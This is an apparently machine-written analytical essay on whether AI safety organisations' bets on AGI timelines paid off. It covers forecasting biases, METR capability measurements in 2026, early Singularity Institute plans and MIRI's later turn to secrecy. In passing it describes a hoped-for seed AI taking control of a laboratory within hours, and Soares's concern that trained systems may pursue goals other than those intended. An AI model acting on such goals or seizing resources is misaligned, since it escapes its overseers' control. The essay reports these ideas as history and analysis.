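# Did AI safety's timeline-driven bets pay off? Eight cases judged in hindsight

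## How to judge a bet on AI timelines after the fact

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, which for many of its members includes human extinction. People in the field have to choose what to work on before they know when dangerous systems will exist. They call their beliefs about that date timelines. A timeline is most useful as a set of probabilities over dates for AI of a stated level of ability, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045. The date at which a forecaster's probability reaches 50% is the median, the figure people quote most often. But two forecasters who share a median of 2045 can differ widely on the chance of such AI by 2030.

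The level of ability a forecast predicts matters as much as the date. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary, so nobody can check a forecast of "AGI by 2035" without knowing which definition it uses. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, so a collection of narrow systems that remade the economy would count, but a brilliant system that never left its laboratory would not.

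A timeline-driven bet is a strategy chosen largely because of a belief about when powerful AI will arrive. For example, an organisation has little reason to fund doctoral students whose best work is twenty years away if it expects AGI within ten years, or to study the quirks of this year's models if it expects AGI in fifty. AI safety groups have made such bets for a quarter of a century, from the plans of the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, in the early 2000s to AI companies' promises between 2023 and 2026 to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

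Asking whether such a bet paid off means asking four separate things:

1. Was the forecast right?
2. Did the action follow from the forecast?
3. Did the action do what its authors wanted it to do?
4. Compared with what alternative?

Whether the forecast was accurate and whether the work was useful are separate questions. A group may get the date badly wrong and still produce something useful, or get the date right and spend the intervening years on work that made no difference. The forecast itself is often harder to judge than it looks. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2020 did not necessarily make an error just because it didn't arrive by then. A forecast with a median in the 2040s is still open, so for now we can only ask whether progress has been faster or slower than it implied.

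One way to test whether an action followed from a timeline is to ask whether the same people would have done it if they had expected a different date. If so, the timeline didn't affect the decision, and its accuracy doesn't matter. Often the action also depends on another premise, such as that powerful AI will resemble the systems of the day, and that premise can be false even if the date is right. The fair way to judge the effects is against the aim people stated at the time, because almost any project can claim some unplanned benefit.

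Comparing a bet with its alternative is the most uncertain part of the judgment, because nobody observes what would have happened without the bet. An evaluator can still ask what else the same money and people would have gone to, and whether somebody else would have done the work a year or two later.

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who asks these questions in late 2026 knows things that the people who made the bets did not. Psychologists distinguish two ways this knowledge distorts judgement.

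Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what its maker could know. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania fifteen medical cases and asked them to rate each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision twice, far apart in the sequence, once after being told that the operation succeeded and once after being told that the man died. The average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same both times. Across all seven matched pairs of cases,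 the gap averaged 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The original study had only twenty students, but its result held up in a larger replication. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, so that nobody could remember and copy an earlier answer. The gap was larger than in the original. It was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient or the physician made the choice in one comparison, and 1.1 in the other, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in 1988.

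Baron and Hershey acknowledge that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If a judge does not know what odds the decision-maker faced, a bad result is some evidence that the odds were bad. Results also help to estimate the odds when similar decisions come up again. If an AI safety group wrote its probabilities down, a judge does not need to guess them from the result. But the group's successors will face similar choices, and they can learn something from a failed forecast about the method behind it.

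Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments date from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one of them, students in Jerusalem read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then gave probabilities for four possible endings. For some students, the passage also presented one of the four as the true ending. Students who were given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Across all the events and endings Fischhoff tested, reporting an ending raised the probability students gave it by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who believed the British had won also gave more weight to the detail that British officers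 had learned caution after sharp reverses.

Asking people to ignore the outcome does not help much. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the reported ending still gained 9.2 points. He also describes a study in which people estimated the likelihood of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had happened.

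The evidence for hindsight bias is shakier than for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work, one successful and two failed. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore what they knew. Even if the effect is smaller than Fischhoff found, relying on what people wrote before the event takes so little effort that it is still worth doing. If a researcher recalls in 2026 that he always expected language models to get this far, his memory is weak evidence that he did.

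### A good bet that loses

Suppose a funder has one grant to give. Plan S, for short timelines, pays for quick work on current AI systems. Plan L, for long timelines, pays for training researchers and building theory that needs decades to mature. The funder scores each plan by how much it would reduce the danger from AI, which depends on whether AGI comes within ten years.

| | AGI within ten years | AGI later | Expected value at 50% |
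|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Plan L | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, plan S is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*, and plan L is worth 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*. The two are equal when 13*p* = 5, so S is the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 5/13, about 38%. A quicker way to find this threshold is to divide the possible loss from choosing S by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. Choosing S over L loses 5 points if AGI comes late (1 against 6) and gains 8 if it comes early (10 against 2), so the threshold is 5/(5 + 8).

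A funder who believes in even odds should therefore choose S, and will regret it half the time. At 40%, S still has the higher expected value, 4.6 to 4.4, but will turn out to be the worse plan 60% of the time. The absence of AGI ten years later therefore doesn't show whether the funder chose well.

The critic would do better to question the scores. If quick work has more lasting value than the funder assumed, so that S is worth 3 instead of 1 when AGI comes late, the break-even point drops from 38% to 27%. Two funders who both put the chance of early arrival at 30% could then choose opposite plans, each reasoning correctly from their own beliefs about the lasting value of quick work. People seldom write such scores down, which is one reason arguments about timelines so often turn out to be disagreements about the scores.

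A single outcome is weak evidence about the decision, and only somewhat stronger evidence about the forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance by some date, a more cautious one gave it 10%, and the date passes without AGI. The first had put 50% on that result and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the cautious forecaster by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5). An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now put 64% on the cautious forecaster having the better model. If AGI had arrived by then, the evidence would have favoured the other forecaster by a factor of 5.

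The more confident the forecast, the more a miss counts against the forecaster. If the bold forecaster had given 95%, the missed date would count against him by a factor of 18. At 50%, it would take about five independent misses to count against him as much (1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9), and forecasts about AI are rarely independent, because forecasters read the same evidence and one another's work.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

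Judging these bets requires some idea of how far AI has come, which is itself disputed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model in early December 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Such models are usually measured by their time horizon, a metric introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, however long the model itself runs.

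METR's chart for the stricter standard of 80% success shows the time horizon rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account from MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential growth in some abilities and much weaker results on work that calls for judgement. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

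In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond thirty minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If that is right, the steady line on the chart probably understates how much harder the recent gains were.

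The writer Ramez Naam raised a different objection in November 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with what AI companies report about their own staff's work. Naam finds that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a machine can mark.

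The success rate one demands also matters a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents, which are reliable on tasks of a quarter of an hour, had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and far worse at writing the software that serves finished models (25%). OpenAI says humans remain central to the work. It is hard to read these numbers as AGI by the ordinary definition, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasts that put AGI before 2026 have missed, and later ones remain open.

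The pace of AI progress alarmed the field in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that four of its researchers spent at the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself but warned that this share is very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the gain, though METR is confident that faster growth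 in computing power does not explain it.

Forecasts changed immediately, but they still differed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Most people in the same circle think such dangers are more likely a few years off, and many outside it reject the premises. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that alarmed people tend to merge. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for AI that fully automates AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress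 would then explode, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

The new estimate was also higher than some researchers had expected. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts the new estimate several months ahead of AI 2027, the fast scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, but Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold.

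## The Singularity Institute expects AGI within a decade, 2000 to 2010

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old American who had been writing about artificial intelligence online since his teens, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. The founders intended to create it themselves and hoped to do so within about a decade.

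### A race against nanotechnology

Before the institute was founded, Yudkowsky (2000) set out its strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed to write a "seed AI", a program that begins less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next redesign, until it is far more intelligent than humans. He thought this was urgent because he believed that nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that assemble things atom by atom, would soon lead to nuclear war or to weapons that could kill everything on Earth. He wanted a superhuman mind to exist first, because it might have the power to prevent the catastrophe.

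He worked out how much time there was using "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates, his estimates of when each technology would arrive if progress kept its present pace and none of the others on his list came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive ten years before AI if nobody intervened. AI research was easy to fund and fairly easy to speed up, so he thought a determined effort could bring AI forward by a decade, but no effort could bring uploading forward by thirty years. So he set a target of 2010 for the finished AI, with 2005 preferable. He noted that 2010 was a deadline, not the most likely date.

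Asked on a mailing list about the 2020 figure, Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Re: Singularity?* that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things". He said he wanted to have it done by 2005.

The schedule thus depended on a forecast about nanotechnology. If Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology in 2030, he would have expected AI to arrive first without his help, and would have had much less reason to hurry. The action did follow from the forecast, but the forecast was wrong, because as of late 2026 nobody has built the machines he expected.

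Besides its timeline, the plan depended on the premise that whatever superintelligence came first would be good. Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that humanity was in no position to be picky about the kind of Singularity it got. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled having once been sure that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical, and added that "Friendly AI", his term for AI designed to be benevolent, had complicated the matter. MIRI's own history, published in 2024, describes the original aim as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that assumption is false, winning the race could itself be disastrous.

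Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project to build. He expected volunteers to write the core as open-source software and companies to pay for the rest, because early versions would help programmers write and debug code. That guess was more accurate than his dates, since coding help is now one of the main things AI companies sell. He estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would fund two programmers for three years. He rejected the idea that AI needed only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", but companies have built today's leading models in a way much closer to that idea than to anything he proposed.

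By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note declaring much of the plan obsolete. He now thought the job needed fewer resources, so the institute would have a private team design the seed AI in three stages, with no open-source effort and perhaps no industry. His earlier *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which the institute borrows the world's spare computing power and starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008. By ten that morning the AI controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and by two in the afternoon the Singularity is over.

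### What he predicted, and what he disowned

Later arguments about these forecasts rely heavily on quotation, so the quotations are worth checking against the originals. Besides the texts above, two more mailing-list messages survive, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001) and *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002). The institute's best-known forecast can be found in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by a critic, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance.

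| Written | Date for smarter-than-human AI | What kind of date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | 2020, or 2005 | Forecast without his involvement; his own wish | Yudkowsky, original |
| October 1999 | January 2008 | Hope | Yudkowsky, original |
| 1999–2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Deadline set by nanotechnology | Yudkowsky, original |
| January 2001 | About 2008, perhaps as late as 2020 | Forecast | Yudkowsky, original |
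| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Institute's forecast for its own AI | Quoted by Garfinkel |
| 2001 | 2005 with $100 million a year; otherwise 2008 or so | Targets | Quoted by forum readers |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast | Yudkowsky, original |

The quotations match the originals fairly well. The range of 2005 to 2020 reappears in the message of January 2002. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until anything beyond them seemed unlikely. Garfinkel's heading, which has Yudkowsky predicting a substantial chance of AGI "before 2010", is a little harsher than the words he quotes. Garfinkel also leaves out the next sentence, in which the institute called the date only a guess that depended heavily on funding.

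The forecast was wrong even allowing for its funding caveat. The institute never had $100 million a year, so nobody tested what it would have done with the money, but other AI laboratories were spending far more by 2020 and hadn't reached AGI either.

Garfinkel also quotes a 1999 passage in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky was less definite in the plan, where he gave a 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015. He put the halfway point at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier. Looking back on his 1999 dates, he later wrote that it was unfair to blame a teenager for giving no probabilities, because almost nobody attached them to forecasts then. But he had given them for nanotechnology, though only a best guess for AI, and had written in the same plan that people should express beliefs as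 "curves and probabilities".

The message of January 2001 shows why the dates got so early. A member of the mailing list remembered Yudkowsky's date moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked why. Yudkowsky's main reason was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power that a human-level mind needs by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain spends most of its parallel capacity making up for slow parts, and a fast machine would need far less capacity. Nanotechnology had also advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had switched from estimating when the Singularity was practically certain to have happened to estimating when he would have to act to get something done before it.

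So "2008" was partly a forecast and partly a planning date, and the forecast rested mostly on his confidence in a design that nobody had built. In 1999 the expected dates were the reason for the plan, but by 2001 they came from the plan itself, so they were no longer an independent reason to follow it.

Yudkowsky has since disowned most of this. In an undated notice on his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. The notice covers every row of the table except the last, which repeats the 2001 range a few weeks after the cut-off. In a separate note added to the plan in 2001, he withdrew the method while his predicted dates were still getting earlier.

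### From building an AI to mathematics

The institute's public language became vaguer within a few years. An April 2004 blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), reproduced what appears to be the institute's self-description, in which smarter-than-human intelligence would become possible "in the next few years or decades".

The larger change was in the institute's view of morality. By MIRI's own account, the institute had stopped assuming that a smarter mind would be kinder, and around 2003 it turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem. It still intended to build the AI. Garfinkel quotes a recruitment text, which he dates to 2005 or earlier, in which Yudkowsky said his newest theory might let the project manage with fewer people, though they would have to be brilliant.

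Between about 2006 and 2012 the institute put much of its effort into gathering people through its Singularity Summit conferences and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its official mission also changed in those years, from creating a Friendly, self-improving AI, the goal at its founding, to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and improving humanity's odds of surviving new technology, the goal by 2010. Yet in a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky still described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it, because, he said, somebody had to.

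By this time, the case no longer included precise dates. In *intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, warned readers that any gut feeling about when digital intelligence would arrive was probably wrong.

The institute's 2013 strategy ended this period. It had already passed the Summit to another organisation and moved its training in rationality to a new one. Now it cut back public outreach and concentrated on mathematical problems that it thought any safe self-improving AI would raise, such as how a system should reason about logical facts it cannot yet prove, or how it can trust a successor that it has designed itself. New bylaws provided for the institute to build an advanced AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser wrote that he hoped it never would be. (After 2017 MIRI moved again, to research that it mostly kept to itself.)

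### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

Garfinkel published his post in June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky told readers that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. He argued that Yudkowsky had a mixed record at best of forecasting technology and tended to make dramatic claims with too much confidence. He concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk no more than to any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject.

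Garfinkel considered two predictions fairly clear failures: that nanotechnology would bring extinction, and that a small team at the institute would build AGI. He added some cases that he admitted were open to dispute. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. Garfinkel pointed out that progress since then has depended on vast amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps.

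Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full list would look better for Yudkowsky. After the discussion, he said he would now either drop the conclusion about deference or defend it properly, because he had listed evidence without weighing it against Yudkowsky's long experience. He explained that he had first thought of the examples as the beliefs that drove each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had chosen the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. When he realised that he could not show they were representative, he labelled them cherry-picked instead of doing the full count. He also narrowed his criticism of the Hanson debate to the claim that nobody in the 2000s had good enough arguments to be highly confident of a sudden takeoff.

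Garfinkel's opponents objected most to the age of the evidence. One compared using it to digging up someone's school essays, and said he could find worse opinions held by any leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few twenty-year-olds help found an organisation based on a forecast and spend years working on it. The same opponent thought 2005 to 2020 was a reasonable guess to make in 2001, and read it as closer to a 70% range than a 90% one.

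That difference affects how much the miss should count. Suppose a sceptic in 2001 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2020. If the institute's range meant a 70% chance, AGI's failure to arrive favours the sceptic by a factor of three (0.9/0.3). If it meant 90%, the factor is nine (0.9/0.1). The nanotechnology miss adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same person made both forecasts in the same few years and each partly influenced the other. Even a factor of three is real evidence against the way Yudkowsky was forecasting in 2001, though it is weaker evidence about how he forecast twenty years later.

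The researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought a mixed record was to be expected from pioneering work, and that people mostly defer to others to learn which ideas to take seriously. His example was a proposal to fund work on Yudkowsky's health, whose value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% probability and Ngo gives them 10%. If Yudkowsky's figure is halved for overconfidence and given 30% of the weight, with the other 70% on Ngo's, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. That is about double Ngo's own estimate, but he thought a factor of two would seldom change a grant decision in such an uncertain field.

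Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the gaps are often factors of thousands. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone has to divide the value of work against extinction from pandemics by 10,000, while someone who puts the chance below 50% divides it by less than two. Shah seems right about decisions that depend on a probability, which include most bets on timelines. A strategist who takes a bold forecaster's ideas seriously still has to estimate how many years remain before AGI.

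In 2023, a commenter defended Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020, arguing that it may turn out closer than almost any other prediction from the time. The commenter inferred that the estimate implied about a 30% chance of superintelligence during the 2020s, when most people would have said zero and the more thoughtful perhaps 1%.

This is fair when the comparison is with general opinion, although the question is still open in late 2026. The comparison looks different against the few people who had published dates. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that it would take less than thirty years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 thought superintelligence plausible in the first third of the century. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, repeated that he would be surprised if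 it came before 2005 or after 2030. If that meant a 90% chance between those years, spread evenly, Vinge gave the 2020s about 36%, slightly more than the commenter attributes to Yudkowsky.

A worse problem for the defence is that Yudkowsky moved away from the 2020 estimate within sixteen months. By January 2001 he was telling the mailing list that even 2025 lay "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". The 2020 date may yet look good, but it was an estimate for a world without his own project.

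### Was it a mistake to plan on building it?

In 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew then. His argument does not depend on whether 2008 was too early. His main reason was that some safety problems are "illegible", meaning that the people building the system do not recognise them as problems, so a small team could solve every problem it knew about and still launch a disastrous system. Dai had opposed the institute's plan since 2004, and preferred to delay AI while using embryo selection or cloning to increase the number of exceptionally able people.

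Others questioned whether MIRI had held this plan in quite that form. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. The same year, Yudkowsky told funders that the work need not happen in MIRI's basement. He did insist on a project that took the danger seriously, because he had little hope of handing a set of results to some unrelated AI project thirty years later. In the mid-2010s the goal became more modest, shifting from an AI that would steer the whole future to a limited one that would do a single task to end the period of danger.

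Dai's objection is strong because it doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. More time would help a team find hidden problems, but a team that cannot see a problem doesn't know how much time it needs. The case for building the AI rests on the belief that somebody will build it anyway, and that a careful group is better than a careless one. This does little to explain how a group can tell that it has been careful enough.

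Dai's alternative, however, does depend on dates. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky considered improving human intelligence but rejected it as too slow. He expected the first people modified as children to be contributing around 2030, too late for a 2010 deadline. A child born in 2005 is twenty-one in 2026, so a programme of the kind Dai wanted would be producing its first adult researchers about now. It might not have been feasible, since nobody in 2004 knew how to select embryos for intelligence, and the institute's budget was too small to change that. Still, the early dates may have harmed the group's thinking most here, because they ruled out every slow option in advance.

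### What lasted

The institute never built a seed AI. As far as Garfinkel could judge, later AI work has made little clear use of Flare, a programming language the institute sponsored for that purpose, or of Yudkowsky's designs for a general intelligence. The failure was fortunate, because a team that succeeded on the assumptions of early 2000 would have switched on a self-improving system with no method for making it benevolent, believing that none was needed. The founders abandoned that belief a few years later.

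The institute's description of the problem survived. It held that a mind far more capable than ours will pursue whatever goals it happens to have, and that giving it the right ones is difficult. The institute also drew in people who went on to work on that problem. Despite his criticism, Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has probably had a very positive effect by getting many more people to take the danger seriously. It is harder to say how much is due to him. In the same discussion, one commenter credited Yudkowsky with teaching the community to put probabilities on its forecasts, and another replied that the habit had come almost entirely from people such as the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Bryan Caplan.

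Yudkowsky could have stated the problem without the wrong dates, and they probably delayed him. Someone who expects the world to end around 2010 unless a superintelligence arrives first has little reason to ask whether the superintelligence will be kind. Yudkowsky began asking this because he gave up a belief about morality, and his argument would be the same if AGI were a century away. The dates do not seem to have been necessary for recruiting either, since most of the outreach took place after 2006, when the institute was already speaking of "years or decades".

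The institute is harder to judge. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding it, and without that deadline Yudkowsky might have kept writing essays or done something else. Bostrom, who had less definite timelines, developed many of the same concerns at a university. The ideas would probably have reached an audience through him, perhaps some years later and with fewer people willing to give up their careers for them.

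## Secrecy at MIRI and OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017 MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, announced that its senior staff expected AGI sooner than they had a year or two earlier. Its small team had spent the previous four years mostly on the mathematics of reasoning and agency, and had generally published its results. Within twenty months MIRI had a new research programme and a rule against publishing most of its results.

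MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists among the evidence for the change the growing funding and profits in AI, and that leading groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, now named AGI as their goal. It also cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that went within months from being unable to beat the weakest Go professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI was struck that AlphaGo contained no great new idea. Existing techniques, given enough computing power, had run into surprisingly few obstacles, which suggested that AGI might also need fewer conceptual breakthroughs.

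MIRI's researchers had become only moderately more inclined to expect AGI before 2035, a smaller change than its consequences suggest. They disagreed about dates, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by then. MIRI published no figures, so the forecast can't be scored in 2035. As of late 2026, the shift toward earlier dates looks right, because AI has mostly advanced faster than outside forecasters expected.

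In an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) excerpted, Yudkowsky argued that researchers cannot tell how many more insights AGI requires, and that the next breakthrough will leave them just as ignorant. Anyone who waits for a clear signal, he argued, will therefore act too late to help much. If he was right, a serious chance of early AGI is enough to justify acting, and MIRI's staff now believed there was one.

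### New foundations in a hurry

MIRI concluded from the shorter timeline that fewer new organisations would have time to enter the field before AGI, so its relations with the existing ones mattered more. It also concluded that its research had to be useful sooner, and in a world where AGI would more probably resemble present-day machine learning.

By December 2017, MIRI (2017) had worked backwards from a good future to what it should do now. It thought humanity would need a stable period in which to think before making irreversible choices. To get one, a careful project with a lead over its rivals would have to build an AGI of limited ability and use it for the few engineering tasks that would end the immediate danger. Its developers would need to understand what each part of the system was computing. MIRI doubted that most approaches to AGI would allow this unless somebody had chosen them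 for it early on, so it aimed to help find ones that would. It planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers, and to raise its budget from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019.

MIRI (2018) described the programme in a November post by its executive director, Nate Soares. The most ambitious part sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps, each slightly reducing its errors on the training data. The resulting network can be very capable without anybody knowing how it works inside.

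Soares also feared that a system trained by gradient descent might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people enjoy video games and use birth control. He wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent whose products people could understand and direct, even if it was slower or less efficient. The rest of the programme looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and ran experiments on alignment problems deeper than any previously put into software. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers.

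Soares called the purpose of the work "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He didn't expect the work to classify pictures of cats any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would find it of purely academic interest.

The post gave the timeline as a reason for urgency. Soares wrote that MIRI's view "implies that haste is essential" because AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe, especially if people built it by brute force. The speed of recent progress also alarmed many of his colleagues. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to find a rare kind of mathematician. It now believed that good engineers could contribute too, so it could turn money into progress faster.

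MIRI's forecast seems to explain the programme's pace and hiring better than its choice of subject. If AGI is close, it will probably come from the methods already in use, and there is little time to invent a replacement and persuade the leading companies to adopt it. MIRI argued that a system built on current principles would be too opaque to align in practice, however much people improved it, so a slim chance of replacing those principles was better than none. That argument rests on pessimism about gradient descent, and it would be stronger if AGI were forty years away. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, had also begun the forerunner of the programme around 2015, before MIRI changed its view.

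### Why MIRI stopped publishing

The same post announced that MIRI's research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that no other prominent group in the field had gone that far.

One reason for MIRI's secrecy was that its results might speed up AI. Soares explained the uncertainty with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so publishing it would do no harm. Probability theory does not itself classify images, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them widely, but if they were like probability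 theory, spreading them might bring AGI closer. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which they were, and that finding out might take many years.

MIRI's staff also said they thought more freely in private. Researchers held back from ideas that might help build dangerous AI until they had examined the consequences. They reported brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that ideas would not be shared outside. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues first and ask whether it was safe only if somebody wanted to publish it.

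Secrecy also saved the time it takes to write papers. Soares thought that most of MIRI's results were too half-formed to help outsiders. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electricity and magnetism became far easier for other scientists to use after James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Writing for outsiders also distracted researchers, who kept translating their ideas into language others would accept. Finally, MIRI could publish a result later, when it better understood the risks and could choose whom to tell.

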